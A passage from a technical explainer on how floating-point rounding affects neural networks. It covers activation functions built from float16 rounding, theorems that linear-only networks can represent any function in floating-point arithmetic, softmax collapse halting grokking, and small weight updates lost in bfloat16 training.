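| Leaky ReLU | 99.39% | 73.11% | 78.17% |
| tanh | 98.93% | 67.82% | 78.53% |
| Logistic | 98.20% | 56.83% | 72.05% |
| grad1 | 97.29% | 53.56% | 78.92% |
| plus64 | 82.66% | 43.60% | 75.41% |
| None (identity) | 81.96% | 41.07% | 75.98% |

Leaky ReLU, a variant of ReLU that multiplies negative inputs by 0.1, did best on images. The grad1 network scored lower than the networks using the three ordinary activation functions on images but had the highest accuracy on chess. Murphy gives one score per network, so grad1's lead of less than half a point over tanh on chess may be chance.

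The identity network is a weak baseline. Other linear classifiers reach 92% to 94% on MNIST, so some of the gap between 82% and 97% probably reflects Murphy's training settings, which he warns are poorly tuned. Even so, 97.29% is well above the accuracy of those classifiers.

He also ran a test that OpenAI did not report for the 2017 network. He multiplied out each trained network into the single linear layer it would equal in exact arithmetic, and measured the accuracy again.

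| Activation function | MNIST, before → after | CIFAR-10, before → after | Chess, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| grad1 | 97.29% → 39.19% | 53.56% → 30.58% | 78.92% → 58.19% |
| plus64 | 82.66% → 82.01% | 43.60% → 32.76% | 75.41% → 75.78% |
| None (identity) | 81.96% → 81.98% | 41.07% → 41.04% | 75.98% → 75.98% |

Flattening barely changes the identity network, so the procedure does little harm on its own. The grad1 network depends heavily on rounding, and its equations describe a much worse classifier than the one the machine runs. Losing the zig-zag causes only part of the drop. Flattening also gets the overall scale wrong because, as Murphy notes, 1.0365x is not a good straight-line approximation to grad1.

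The evidence for plus64 is weaker. Murphy writes that its small nonlinearity seems to give it an advantage over the identity, and that its flattened version is worse on every task, but his chess figures contradict both statements. He also suggests that the slight changes in the identity network may mean that deep networks use rounding internally. On MNIST, however, the change is only 0.02 percentage points, or two images in 10,000, as one would expect if rounding changed the classification of a few borderline images.

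Foerster and Murphy both arranged for rounding to affect the activations, Foerster by scaling them down and Murphy by choosing constants. Evolution strategies had to find the dead zone through trial runs, whereas Murphy worked out the shape of his function in advance and supplied its slope to backpropagation. During training he replaced the 501 multiplications with the table, which made grad1 an ordinary activation function with an unusual shape. His networks therefore show that gradient descent can use a rounding effect that someone has already measured, but not whether it would find one unaided.

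### Computing with rounding alone

A chain of additions and multiplications by positive constants cannot reverse the order of two inputs, even with rounding. Combining chains removes this limit. In float16, x − 4096 − x + 4096, computed from left to right, gives 2 for x = −1.5 and 0 for x = −3, though in exact arithmetic it is always 0. Murphy used computer search to find combinations that approximate the sine function and x². The one for x² uses 112,204 operations.

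He also built functions that respond to just one of 256 intervals between −1 and 1. A weighted sum of these works as a lookup table. He used such tables to design a random number generator that passed all 106 tests in Big Crush, a standard suite. He ran the tests on an equivalent program that uses integers, because the rounding version produces only 25.8 bytes per second.

Logic on single bits takes far fewer operations. To compute the AND of two bits a and b, which is 1 only if both are 1, Murphy multiplies a + b by 0.49853515625, adds 1741 and subtracts 1741. Float16 numbers near 1741 are 1 apart, so adding 1741 rounds the product to the nearest integer. The result is 0 if a + b is 0 or 1, and 1 if a + b is 2. Subtracting twice the AND from a + b gives the exclusive-or of the two bits.

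Murphy used operations like these to rebuild the processor of the Nintendo Entertainment System, a 1980s games console, inside an emulator. Choosing which instruction to run would not be linear, so the program runs all 256 instructions every time and keeps the result of the right one. Ordinary code still handles memory access and interrupts. The emulator completes the first level of *Super Mario Bros.* at 0.1154 frames per second, compared with 3,500 for the original emulator, so 36 seconds of play take more than five hours. Murphy informally calls the operations Turing complete, meaning that with enough memory they could carry out any computation. Other researchers have proved general theorems about what networks of floating-point additions and multiplications can represent.

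### Speed, precision and portability

ReLU needs one comparison per value, while grad1 needs 501 multiplications. A lookup table is fast but isn't mathematically linear, so Murphy treats it as a substitute for the multiplications.

The method also depends on low precision. In a format with p significant binary digits, multiplying a normal number by 1 − 2⁻ᵖ moves it down to the next number in the format, as in float16. But float32 has 8,192 times as many numbers between 1/2 and 1 as float16, so the same zig-zag would take about 4 million multiplications. In bfloat16 it would take only about 62, which suggests that similar tricks might work in that format, a question Murphy left open. However, a network that uses bfloat16 also rounds all its other calculations coarsely.

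Murphy's constants do not work in other formats. In float32, his 500 multiplications are accurate enough that grad1 becomes almost exactly the line 1.0365x. In bfloat16, 1 − 1/2048 rounds to 1, so the multiplications have no effect.

Compilers can remove the effect even when the format stays the same. One GCC option lets the compiler replace (X + Y) − X with Y, according to *Optimizations enabled by -ffast-math* (2021). In *disabling the effects of -ffast-math at specific locations*, Hocevar (2011) shows this happening to a function that rounds by addition and subtraction. With fast math on, the compiled function contains no arithmetic and returns its input unchanged. Placing an empty assembly instruction between the addition and the subtraction restored the rounding, but Hocevar was not sure that this would always work. Murphy prohibits the GCC option.

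The compiler must also round each result to the precision of its format, as Cuoq notes. If the processor keeps extra digits between the addition and the subtraction, the result will still have some or all of the fraction. If the processor's rounding mode is set to round down, the staircase sends 0.9 to 0 instead of 1.

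## What networks without activation functions can represent in floating-point arithmetic

Murphy built his rounding functions one at a time, by hand or by computer search. Hwang and colleagues proved more generally that, for inputs between −1 and 1, a network of linear layers run in floating-point arithmetic can compute any function, up to the rounding of its output.

In exact arithmetic, the same network can represent only affine functions, which are linear functions plus a constant, because its layers collapse into one. No affine function closely approximates |x| on both sides of zero. The classical universal approximation theorem guarantees that a network with a continuous, non-polynomial activation function can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired over a bounded range of inputs. The theorem doesn't cover a network without activation functions, because such a network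 is equivalent to one that uses the identity, a polynomial that returns its input unchanged.

### The theorem

The theorem concerns layers that add from left to right, round after every operation and add the bias last. The arithmetic rounds to the nearest number and keeps subnormals. Write round(y) for the floating-point number nearest to y. Then for every function f that takes d real numbers and returns one, there is a network ν such that

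ν(x) = round(f(x))

for every x whose d entries are floating-point numbers from −1 to 1. The function f does not have to be continuous. It could return 1 for a single floating-point number and 0 for all the others.

A network can match its target function exactly because there are only finitely many possible inputs. Float16 has 30,721 different values from −1 to 1, so a function of one float16 number in that range can be written as a table with 30,721 rows, and the network only has to produce the correct output for each row. In exact arithmetic there are infinitely many possible inputs, and a network can generally only approximate its target.

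The format needs at least five exponent bits and four significant binary digits, and its precision must not be too high for its exponent range. Float16, bfloat16, float32 and float64 all qualify. The activation function must return exactly 0 for some input and a value of moderate size for another. It must also have a gap between its outputs at two neighbouring floating-point numbers, η and the next one up, η⁺, with outputs for inputs below η on η's side of the gap and outputs for inputs above η⁺ on the other side. It must not rise or fall too steeply away from η. The identity meets all these conditions, as do ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and five other common activation functions if the software rounds their values correctly.

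Proofs for exact arithmetic don't carry over. One of them relies on a small network that computes

½ [ReLU(x + y) − ReLU(−x − y) − ReLU(x − y) − ReLU(y − x)],

which equals the smaller of x and y. Hwang and colleagues point out that rounding breaks it. For the float16 inputs 1 and 2⁻¹², absorption turns both x + y and x − y into 1, and the network returns 0.

The full theorem also covers interval analysis, a method that runs a network on ranges of numbers instead of single numbers. Engineers use it to prove that small changes to an input cannot change a network's answer. It is fast but often overestimates the range of outputs. The theorem guarantees a network for which the analysis returns exactly the smallest and largest values of round(f(x)) over any box of inputs, meaning one range per entry. So for any classifier that is robust to small changes, there is a network that gives the same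 answers and that interval analysis can prove robust. When the paper appeared, the best provably robust networks scored below 63% on CIFAR-10, while ordinary networks scored above 99%. That gap is not explained by a limit on what provably robust networks can represent.

### A step function from additions and multiplications

The proof starts by building a step function. The five-bit toy format from the first section is too small to meet the theorem's conditions, but it can still show how this works. Its values from −1 to 1 are the nine multiples of 0.25.

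In exact arithmetic, repeatedly replacing x with (x + 0.25)/2 moves every number towards 0.25, the only number this rule leaves unchanged. In the toy format, it also leaves 0 and 0.5 unchanged. It takes 0 to 0.125, which is halfway between 0 and 0.25, and the tie rule rounds that to 0. It takes 0.5 to 0.375, which rounds back to 0.5. After two passes, every negative input has reached 0 and every input above 0.25 has reached 0.5. Doubling the result and applying the rule once more turns both 0.25 and 0.5 into 0.5, and a final doubling gives 1.

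| Input | After two passes | Doubled, then a third pass | Doubled again | Exact arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.125 |
| −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.375 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.625 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.875 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.125 |

Each operation is a linear layer with one unit. In exact arithmetic, the layers compose to x/2 + 5/8, but in floating-point arithmetic they compute a function that is 0 for x ≤ 0 and 1 for x > 0.

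Hwang and colleagues use this rule with the format's smallest subnormal number in place of 0.25. They say in their proof that every positive number ends at that subnormal, but all larger numbers actually end at twice that value. The extra doubling and third pass correct this error.

For other activation functions, the proof does the same thing around η. A series of layers maps every number up to η to η, and every number from η⁺ upwards to η⁺. Since the format has no number between η and η⁺, rounding can keep the two apart however often the layers shrink the distances between numbers. Two more layers then map η to an input where the activation function returns 0, and η⁺ to one where it returns some other constant. An extra layer at the start lets the designer choose the threshold.

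### From steps to any function

If step(x) is the function in the table, then step(x − 0.25) − step(x − 0.5) is 1 when x = 0.5 and 0 for the other eight inputs, so it detects 0.5. Similar differences detect the other inputs. Multiplying each detector by the desired output for its input and adding the nine results gives any function of one toy number. The sum is exact because at most one term is nonzero for any input.

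The subtraction above does not satisfy interval analysis. If x ranges from 0.25 to 1, each of the two steps ranges from 0 to 1, so the analysis allows their difference to be anything from −1 to 1, though the detector is never negative. Hwang and colleagues use a longer construction that avoids this problem. Their detector for the range from a to b adds two steps, one that is on when x ≥ a and one that is on when x ≤ b, and applies a third step that is on only if both are. For an input with several entries, the network adds the detectors for each entry and tests whether all of them are on.

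This last sum fails if it has too many entries. In float16, a left-to-right sum of ones stops growing at 2048 because of absorption. The proof therefore adds the detectors in groups and then combines the groups.

To detect an arbitrary set of inputs, the network next adds the outputs of the detectors for all the boxes that fit inside the set and tests whether any of them is on. There can be so many boxes that the exact sum would exceed the largest floating-point number, but with well-chosen weights, absorption stops the sum from growing before it overflows.

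Finally, the network builds the target function from the function's output values. Suppose these are never negative, and list the format's values in increasing order as 0 = z₀ < z₁ < z₂ < …. For each zᵢ above 0, a detector adds roughly zᵢ − zᵢ₋₁ to the output on inputs where the target is at least zᵢ. The running total moves up the list and stops at the target's value. The contributions can be approximate because rounding moves each total to the next number in the format. In the toy format, for example, adding anything between 0.125 and 0.375 to 1 gives 1.25.

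### Simulating every program that halts

A straight-line program carries out a fixed list of operations, without loops or branches. Hwang and colleagues prove that straight-line programs using only floating-point addition, multiplication and constants can simulate every program that always halts, takes finite floating-point numbers as input, and returns finite or infinite ones. This holds for all finite inputs, including those outside the range from −1 to 1.

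The reason is again that there are finitely many inputs. A program that always halts, however long it runs, amounts to a table with one answer per input, and the construction can reproduce any such table. The step function works over the whole format because repeated halving brings even the largest numbers down to the smallest, which takes fewer than 300 passes in float32. The proof never multiplies two variables together, so each of these programs would compute an affine function in exact arithmetic.

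The result does not extend to infinite inputs, because adding a number to infinity or multiplying infinity by a number never gives a finite number. No such program can therefore return 5 for infinity and 6 for some other input. The result is also weaker than the Turing completeness that Murphy informally claimed for his operations, because each program takes a fixed number of fixed-size inputs.

### Other orders of addition

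Parallel hardware rarely adds from left to right. In *Expressive Power of Floating-Point Neural Networks with Arbitrary Reduction Orders*, Park, Hwang and colleagues (2026) allow other orders, and describe each one as a tree. For example, one machine might add four numbers as ((a + b) + c) + d and another as (a + b) + (c + d). A machine may use any tree, but it must always use the same one for a given number of terms. They prove that networks with the identity activation function can still represent every function, whatever the trees, for inputs up to about a quarter of the format's largest number.

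Four layers are enough for this construction because a single layer adds a long series of constants to x, and each addition rounds. Hwang and colleagues instead repeat a rounding step over many layers. The effect resembles Murphy's trick of adding a constant and subtracting it again.

The result of a floating-point sum can depend on the order of addition. In float16, adding x, 2048 and −2048 from left to right rounds x, but adding 2048 and −2048 first cancels them and leaves x unrounded. Park and colleagues handle this by padding the sum with zeros, which don't change the total. On a machine that adds in pairs, ((a + b) + (c + 0)) + ((d + 0) + (0 + 0)) gives the same result as adding a, b, c and d from left to right. The padding can make the sum much longer. Reproducing a left-to-right sum of 30 numbers on this machine takes more than 268 million terms, including the zeros.

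The positions of the zeros depend on the machine's tree, so these weights are specific to one order of addition, and the proof doesn't provide a set that works for all orders. A deeper network can avoid this dependence, at least for the identity and finite outputs. In the toy construction, most sums have only one nonzero term, and the rest add or subtract ones and zeros. For an input with several entries, the network also has to count how many detectors are on, but small whole numbers add exactly in any order. The same design works in larger formats and gives a network that computes the same function under every order of addition. The network still relies on rounding, but only in operations on one number and one constant.

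Park and colleagues also allow for activation functions that the software computes inexactly. They measure the error in gaps between neighbouring floating-point numbers. In float32, for inputs from 0 to 8, the largest error they found was 9 gaps for GELU, 3 for Mish and 0 for ReLU. Their theorem holds for errors of up to 10 gaps on that range in formats with at least eight significant bits, such as bfloat16.

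A necessary condition under any order of addition is that, for every two different inputs, some choice of weights and bias in the first layer gives them different values after the activation function. If every possible first layer gives two inputs the same values, later layers cannot produce different outputs for them.

Cosine fails this test over a wide range of inputs. In float16, cos(x) rounds to 1 whenever |x| is below about 0.022. To separate 0 from the smallest subnormal number, 2⁻²⁴, the first layer has to add a bias that moves them out of this flat region. Float16 numbers there are 2⁻¹⁶ apart, so the two inputs stay distinct after the addition only if the weight is at least about 128. But multiplying an input of 8192 by such a weight overflows to infinity, and the cosine of infinity is NaN. Because cosine is not a polynomial, the classical theorem says that a network using it can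 approximate any continuous function in exact arithmetic, which a network using the identity cannot do. In floating-point arithmetic, however, a network using the identity can represent every function over this range, and one using cosine cannot.

### The gradients of such networks

Automatic differentiation gives the step function in the table a slope of 1/2 at every input, which is the slope of the line x/2 + 5/8. For any network whose activation function is the identity, the software computes the gradient of the output with respect to the input by multiplying the weight matrices together, without using the input. The computed gradient is therefore the same everywhere, even though such a network can represent any function.

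The theorem by Park and colleagues on choosing outputs and gradients independently does not apply to networks without activation functions. It requires an activation function whose slope at one point is less than half its slope at another, and the identity function has a slope of 1 everywhere. For networks with activation functions such as ReLU or tanh, Park and colleagues suggest that choosing a gradient of zero for every input could protect against attacks that use gradients to find inputs the network gets wrong.

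They also prove that in floating-point arithmetic, doubling the derivative of the loss with respect to a network's output can produce an unrelated gradient with respect to the input. In exact arithmetic, the gradient would double. The difference arises because the rounding errors in a chain of multiplications depend on the starting number. The only restriction is that reversing the sign of the loss derivative must reverse the sign of the gradient. For float32, the construction needs 567 layers. Both theorems concern gradients with respect to the input, whereas training uses gradients with respect to the weights, so they do not show what networks can learn through training.

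### Size, training and changes of format

The networks in these proofs are far too large to build for most purposes. The four-layer construction has at least one detector for every possible input, and there are about 10³⁵¹⁸ possible MNIST images if each pixel is a float16 number from −1 to 1. Hwang and colleagues published Python code for their construction, but even with a single float16 input, one of its detectors may have to add up 472 million intervals.

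A network with P 16-bit weights has at most 2^(16P) possible settings, while there are close to 2^(16N) functions from N possible inputs to float16 outputs. Most functions therefore need about as many weights as there are possible inputs, and no better proof could reduce that number much. Useful functions are not typical, though, and Foerster's network recognised digits with fewer than a million weights.

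That network is also some evidence that training can find weights that exploit rounding, at least with evolution strategies and a helpful choice of scale. The theorems guarantee only that suitable weights exist.

The weights also depend on the number format. In float32, the toy network's operations are all exact for the nine inputs in the example, so the same weights and biases compute the line x/2 + 5/8 instead of the step. The theorem provides a network for each format, but not a single network that works in all of them.

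Flush to zero has a similar effect. The step function for the full range of a format uses the smallest subnormal number as its bias. If a machine treats subnormals as zero, the bias becomes zero and repeated halving takes every input to 0. The theorems assume arithmetic with subnormals, so they do not apply to the arithmetic that Foerster's network used.

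## How rounding in the softmax stops learning

In the networks described so far, rounding changes the function a network computes. It can also affect training by removing part of the gradient. The best-studied example involves grokking, in which a network fits its training data long before it answers new examples correctly.

*Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) first reported the effect in small transformers that filled in tables of arithmetic modulo a prime number. Modulo 97, numbers wrap around after 96, so 90 + 10 is 3. Each number was a separate symbol, with nothing to indicate its size or order. One network, trained on half of the table for modular division, got nearly all of its training examples right within 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on the other half barely moved for 100,000 steps and took close to a million to approach 100%.

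That run used Adam without weight decay, to show how late generalisation can begin. In other experiments, adding weight decay more than halved the data a network needed, compared with most other changes tested. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained one-layer transformers on 30% of the addition table modulo 113. The networks trained with weight decay generalised after about 10,000 passes through the data. Networks trained without any regularisation, such as weight decay or randomly switching off units during training, did not generalise. Too much weight decay also prevents grokking, according to *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026).

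A network can sometimes grok without weight decay, but it often fails, especially on small datasets. In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) studied datasets close to the size that separates success from failure. Without weight decay, test accuracy on these datasets sometimes starts to rise and then abruptly stops improving. They traced the stop to absorption in the softmax.

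### Softmax collapse

Let y be the correct class. The logit margin is

m = z_y − log Σ_{j≠y} exp(z_j).

When the correct class has the largest logit, the usual subtraction of that logit makes the correct class contribute exactly 1 to the softmax denominator, and the other classes contribute e⁻ᵐ in total. The loss and its gradient are

loss = log(1 + e⁻ᵐ)
gradient for the correct logit = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ) − 1
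gradient for a wrong logit z_j = exp(z_j − z_y)/(1 + e⁻ᵐ).

In exact arithmetic, the loss gradients with respect to the logits sum to zero. The correct logit's gradient is negative, so training raises that logit by as much as it lowers all the others combined.

If e⁻ᵐ is so small that 1 + e⁻ᵐ rounds to 1, the softmax denominator is exactly 1. The loss then becomes log 1 = 0, and the correct logit's gradient becomes 1 − 1 = 0. This is called softmax collapse. The wrong logits keep their gradients because the program computes each exp(z_j − z_y) without adding it to anything larger.

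*A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen, 2026) gives the example of the logits (9, −9, −9), where the first class is correct. Subtracting the largest logit from each gives (0, −18, −18), and e⁻¹⁸ is about 1.52 × 10⁻⁸.

| Quantity | Exact arithmetic | float32 |
|---|---|---|
| Denominator | 1.0000000305 | 1 |
| Loss | 3.05 × 10⁻⁸ | 0 |
| Gradient, correct logit | −3.05 × 10⁻⁸ | 0 |
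| Gradient, each wrong logit | 1.52 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.52 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Sum of gradients | 0 | 3.05 × 10⁻⁸ |

Subtracting the largest logit doesn't prevent this, because absorption depends on the ratio between the exponentials, which the subtraction leaves unchanged.

### The thresholds

In a format with p significant bits, the next number after 1 is 1 + 2⁻⁽ᵖ⁻¹⁾, and the halfway point between them is 1 + 2⁻ᵖ. Rounding to nearest returns 1 for any value from 1 up to and including the halfway point. Collapse therefore begins when e⁻ᵐ ≤ 2⁻ᵖ, or m ≥ p × ln 2.

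| Format | Collapse begins at margin | Correct class's probability there | Gap at which a wrong class's exponential becomes subnormal |
|---|---|---|---|
| bfloat16 | 5.5 | 99.6% | 87 |
| float16 | 7.6 | 99.95% | 9.7 |
| float32 | 16.6 | 99.999994% | 87 |
| float64 | 36.7 | 1 − 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 708 |

A loss computed in bfloat16 becomes zero once the network gives the right answer a probability of 99.6%, a level ordinary classifiers often reach. In float32 this happens only at much higher confidence, which few networks reach unless they train long after fitting their data. The last column shows how far below the correct logit a wrong logit must be before the wrong logit's gradient starts to underflow. Every format except float16 has a wide range of margins in which only the correct class's gradient is zero.

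Prieto and colleagues give a slightly different limit for float32. They write that adding any number smaller than 2⁻²³ to 1 leaves 1 unchanged, which would be true if the machine cut off extra digits. With rounding to nearest, numbers between 2⁻²⁴ and 2⁻²³ turn 1 into 1 + 2⁻²³, so the limit is 2⁻²⁴. This changes the corresponding margin from 15.9 to 16.6. The discrepancy does not affect their measurements, because they tested directly whether the computed sum equalled the correct class's exponential. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking or Glitching?*, also use 2⁻²³, and they measure the gap to the highest wrong logit instead of the margin.

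The order of addition matters more. The thresholds in the table assume that the program adds the small exponentials together before adding the 1. If it starts from the 1 and adds the rest one at a time, rounding can discard individual terms that would have counted if summed first. In arithmetic modulo 113, which has 112 wrong classes, collapse in float32 then begins at a margin of 11.9 instead of 16.6 when the wrong logits are equal. If the hardware splits the sum among parallel threads, the threshold falls somewhere in between.

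The gradient becomes inaccurate before it disappears. At a margin of 15, e⁻ᵐ is 2.57 times the gap between 1 and the next float32 number. Adding it to 1 rounds it to 3 gaps, which makes the loss and the correct logit's gradient both 17% too large. The smallest nonzero loss this calculation can produce is about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷.

After collapse, the gradient does little to separate the correct answer from the others. Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the softmax, so only changes in the differences between logits matter. Suppose there are 113 classes and each wrong logit has gradient g. The exact gradient for the correct logit is then −112g, and a small step widens the gap between the correct logit and each wrong one in proportion to 113g. After collapse, the correct logit's gradient is zero, so the same step widens the gap only in proportion to g, a reduction of more than 99%.

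### Why training reaches the threshold

In exact arithmetic the cross-entropy loss is never zero, however confident the network is. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues point out in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017) that when a model can classify all its training data correctly, no finite weights minimise the loss. Larger weights can always lower it further. Nanda and colleagues say that once every training answer is right, the easiest way to reduce the loss is to scale up the logits.

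Scaling up the logits is especially simple in a homogeneous network, which satisfies

f(cθ; x) = cᴸ f(θ; x)

for every input x, all weights θ and every c > 0. A ReLU network without biases is homogeneous, with L equal to its number of layers. In a three-layer network, making every weight 14.5% larger multiplies the logits by 1.5. If they were (6, −6, −6), they become (9, −9, −9). The loss falls by a factor of about 400, from 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ to 3 × 10⁻⁸, but no prediction changes, on the training data or anywhere else. In float32, this step also takes the example past the threshold.

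Prieto and colleagues call this process naïve loss minimisation. Formally, a change d to the weights is a direction of naïve loss minimisation if it lowers the training loss and

f(θ + d; x) = c f(θ; x) for every input x, with some c > 1.

In a homogeneous network that has fitted its training data, d can be a small multiple of the weights. Before the network has fitted the data, scaling up the weights also makes wrong answers more confident, which raises their loss. Networks with biases are not homogeneous in general, but scaling up only the last layer has the same effect on the logits.

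Prieto and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the weight updates and the direction of naïve loss minimisation, which is 1 if the two directions coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular. After the networks had fitted their data, the cosine rose to as much as 0.9 in the output layers. Two random directions in the output layer of their main network, which has 22,600 weights, would typically have a cosine of less than 0.01. They saw similar behaviour in networks with and without biases. In a one-layer transformer, the alignment was strongest in the matrices that read the input symbols and those that produce the logits.

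At a cosine of 0.9, the perpendicular part of the update is still about 44% as long as the whole update. This part can change predictions, and in theory it remains useful. *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Lyu and Li, 2019) proves that after a homogeneous network has fitted its data, gradient descent tends to increase the normalised margin, which is the smallest gap between a correct logit and the largest incorrect one, corrected for the size of the weights. Collapse stops both this increase and the scaling.

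Lyu and Li also trained convolutional networks on MNIST, raising the step size as the loss fell, until the loss was about 10⁻⁸⁸¹, far too small for ordinary formats to store. They therefore computed the loss relative to its value one epoch earlier, and replaced log(1 + x) with x when x was tiny to avoid adding x to 1. As the loss fell from 10⁻¹⁰ to its final value, the normalised margin grew by a factor of 21, while test accuracy changed little, from 99.3% to 99.1%. Training beyond the threshold can thus keep changing the direction of the weights, but how much this improves predictions depends on the task.

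Plain gradient descent takes a long time to reach the threshold, because the gradient shrinks along with the loss. Lyu and Li prove that the loss falls roughly in proportion to one over the training time, so each further tenfold drop takes about ten times as long as the last. Adam is much faster, because its steps stay large until the gradients approach ε, a small constant it adds to the denominator when computing each step. With the usual ε of 10⁻⁸, the gradients get that small at about the same point as collapse occurs in float32.

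The training data in grokking tasks is also easy to fit, so scaling begins early. Prieto and colleagues tested this by changing how they encoded the input numbers. Normally each of the 113 numbers has its own input, which is 1 for that number and 0 for all the others. When they instead gave each number a random 14-digit binary code, the training examples were harder to memorise, and training and test accuracy rose together without regularisation.

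The same account explains why weight decay is so effective. Weight decay shrinks the weights along the direction in which naïve loss minimisation enlarges them, and the two effects eventually balance. The problem doesn't arise in the same form with squared error, because logits that overshoot their targets raise the loss. This fits reports that shallow networks trained on squared error can grok without regularisation, though Prieto and colleagues found that networks with more than one hidden layer did not generalise in those settings.

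Large logits can delay generalisation even without softmax collapse. Truong (2026), in *What Does the Weight Norm Control in Grokking?*, trained two-layer networks on modular addition and rescaled the weights after every step to keep their overall size fixed. Increasing that size by 15% made generalisation take 3.4 times as long. Truong then kept the larger weights but divided the logits by a constant before computing the loss, which returned them to their original scale. This removed 83% of the added delay for modulus 59 and 89% for modulus 97. Softmax collapse did not occur at these weight sizes. The slowdown from large logits is therefore partly a property of the equations, although the complete loss of the correct class's gradient comes from rounding.

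### Evidence that collapse causes the stop

In their main experiment, Prieto and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of 200 units on addition modulo 113. The optimizer was AdamW, a version of Adam, without weight decay. They varied the share of the 12,769 possible sums in the training set (40%, 60% or 70%) and the number format of the softmax. At every epoch, they recorded the fraction of training examples in collapse.

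With the larger training sets, test accuracy stopped rising once a large fraction of the examples had collapsed. It stopped earlier in float32 than in float64, and earlier still in float16. Since the runs differed only in number format, this is good evidence that rounding, rather than the data or the optimiser, determines when learning stops.

When networks were trained on 40% of the sums, collapse came before test accuracy improved at all, even in float64. This result alone leaves open whether the networks would have generalised without the collapse. However, networks trained on the same 40% did generalise when Prieto and colleagues replaced the softmax with StableMax, a function designed to avoid absorption.

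They also tried to produce the effect artificially by taking a network that was going to generalise and removing the gradient of the correct class from epoch 6000 onwards. Test accuracy stopped improving, much as it had in the runs with real collapse. But they removed the gradient by multiplying the correct logit by 0, which also changes the probabilities. For the logits (9, −9, −9), the softmax would receive (0, −9, −9), and each wrong logit's gradient would rise from 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ to 1.2 × 10⁻⁴. In real collapse, those gradients keep their values. A closer imitation would compute all the gradients as usual and then set only the correct class's to zero.

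To check that Adam was not responsible, the researchers repeated some runs with gradient descent, dividing the step size by the length of the gradient so that the updates did not shrink. Learning again stopped when the examples collapsed. Another test used 200 MNIST images and a network whose starting weights were 100 times their normal size. Without weight decay, every training example eventually collapsed and test accuracy stopped rising. With weight decay, the weights shrank, the fraction of collapsed examples fell from 100%, and test accuracy improved again.

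Barron and colleagues provide independent evidence for the thresholds. They trained one-layer transformers on half of the addition table modulo 31, this time with weight decay, and changed only the format of the logits at the loss. With the standard loss in bfloat16, the final margin averaged between 5.1 and 5.8 for three values of ε, close to the predicted 5.5. In float32 it averaged between 12.7 and 15.1, because recurring loss spikes repeatedly pushed it back below the threshold of 16.6. In float64, with the usual ε, it settled at 17.9, well below the threshold of 36.7, and every network reached 100% test accuracy. The bfloat16 and float32 networks averaged between 93% and 97%. With weight decay, networks can therefore generalise despite collapse, but somewhat less accurately.

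Prieto and colleagues found that Adam's ε sometimes stopped learning at a tiny loss before softmax collapse did. When all the gradients are much smaller than ε, Adam no longer scales them up, so its steps become negligible, even in exact arithmetic.

Two programs that compute the same softmax formula in the same number format can also differ in whether training continues. PyTorch's official softmax uses a hand-written gradient formula. Prieto and colleagues found that a simple version without that formula could keep learning after the loss had reached exactly zero. They called this a quirk of how PyTorch computes gradients and did not explain it further. One possible explanation is the subtraction of the largest logit. If automatic differentiation includes this step, it gives the largest logit an extra gradient equal to minus the sum of all the others. In exact arithmetic that sum is zero,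 so a programmer can leave the term out. After collapse the sum is e⁻ᵐ/(1 + e⁻ᵐ), and the extra term restores exactly the gradient that rounding had removed.

### Updates too small to change a weight

Even if rounding in the softmax leaves a nonzero gradient, the resulting update may be too small to change a weight, as in the bfloat16 example from the first section. Rounding discards an update smaller than about half the distance from the weight to the next floating-point number. Around 0.1, float32 numbers are about 7.5 × 10⁻⁹ apart. With a step size of 0.01, gradient descent therefore leaves a weight of 0.1 unchanged whenever its gradient is smaller than about 3.7 × 10⁻⁷.

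Prieto and colleagues observed this in a network trained by ordinary gradient descent on 30% of the sums modulo 113. As the gradient shrank, a substantially larger proportion of updates left their weight unchanged. The number of gradients that were exactly zero stayed about the same, so the updates were lost when they were added to the weights. Adam mostly avoids the problem because it scales up small gradients before adding them.

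This rules out an obvious alternative to Adam, running plain gradient descent for longer. Exact arithmetic would not make that practical either, at least in the setting studied in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking* (2023). Lyu, Jin and colleagues trained two-layer ReLU networks on modular addition without weight decay, raising the step size as the loss fell. Test accuracy rose from about 0% to 100% only as the training time, measured as the sum of the step sizes, went from 10¹⁰⁰ to 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. If the loss falls roughly as one over the training time, it would be near 10⁻¹⁰⁰ when accuracy starts to rise, far below the level of about 10⁻¹⁶ at which float64 collapses.

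Lost updates are much more common in bfloat16, where a change must be around 1/256 of the weight's size to be sure of altering it. Reinforcement learning for language models often uses step sizes near 3 × 10⁻⁶, and most of its updates fall below this limit, according to *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026). *AuroraRL* (2026) reports that in Qwen3-8B, a language model with about 8 billion weights, most weights are between 10⁻³ and 10⁻¹ in size and most updates are between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶. After one step, only 1.27% of the weights that had changed in float32 had also changed in the bfloat16 copy. A float32 copy keeps the small changes, which can add up until they show in bfloat16, but they are lost if the only copy is in bfloat16.

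Two methods preserve small updates without a float32 copy. Kahan summation stores the lost part of each update in an extra variable. *Collage* (2024) describes adding this stored amount to the weight once it has grown large enough. In the earlier example of a bfloat16 weight of 1 and repeated changes of −0.001, the weight would first move at the second update. Stochastic rounding chooses at random between the bfloat16 numbers on either side of the exact result, with probabilities that make the result correct on average. The first update would then lower the weight to 0.996 about one time in four and otherwise leave it at 1. *Revisiting BFloat16 Training* (2020) uses each method for weight updates in 16-bit training.

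Neither method helps with softmax collapse. Both preserve updates that are too small to change a weight when added directly, but after collapse the correct class's gradient is exactly zero, so it produces no update to store or round randomly.

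## Whether removing the rounding error restores generalisation

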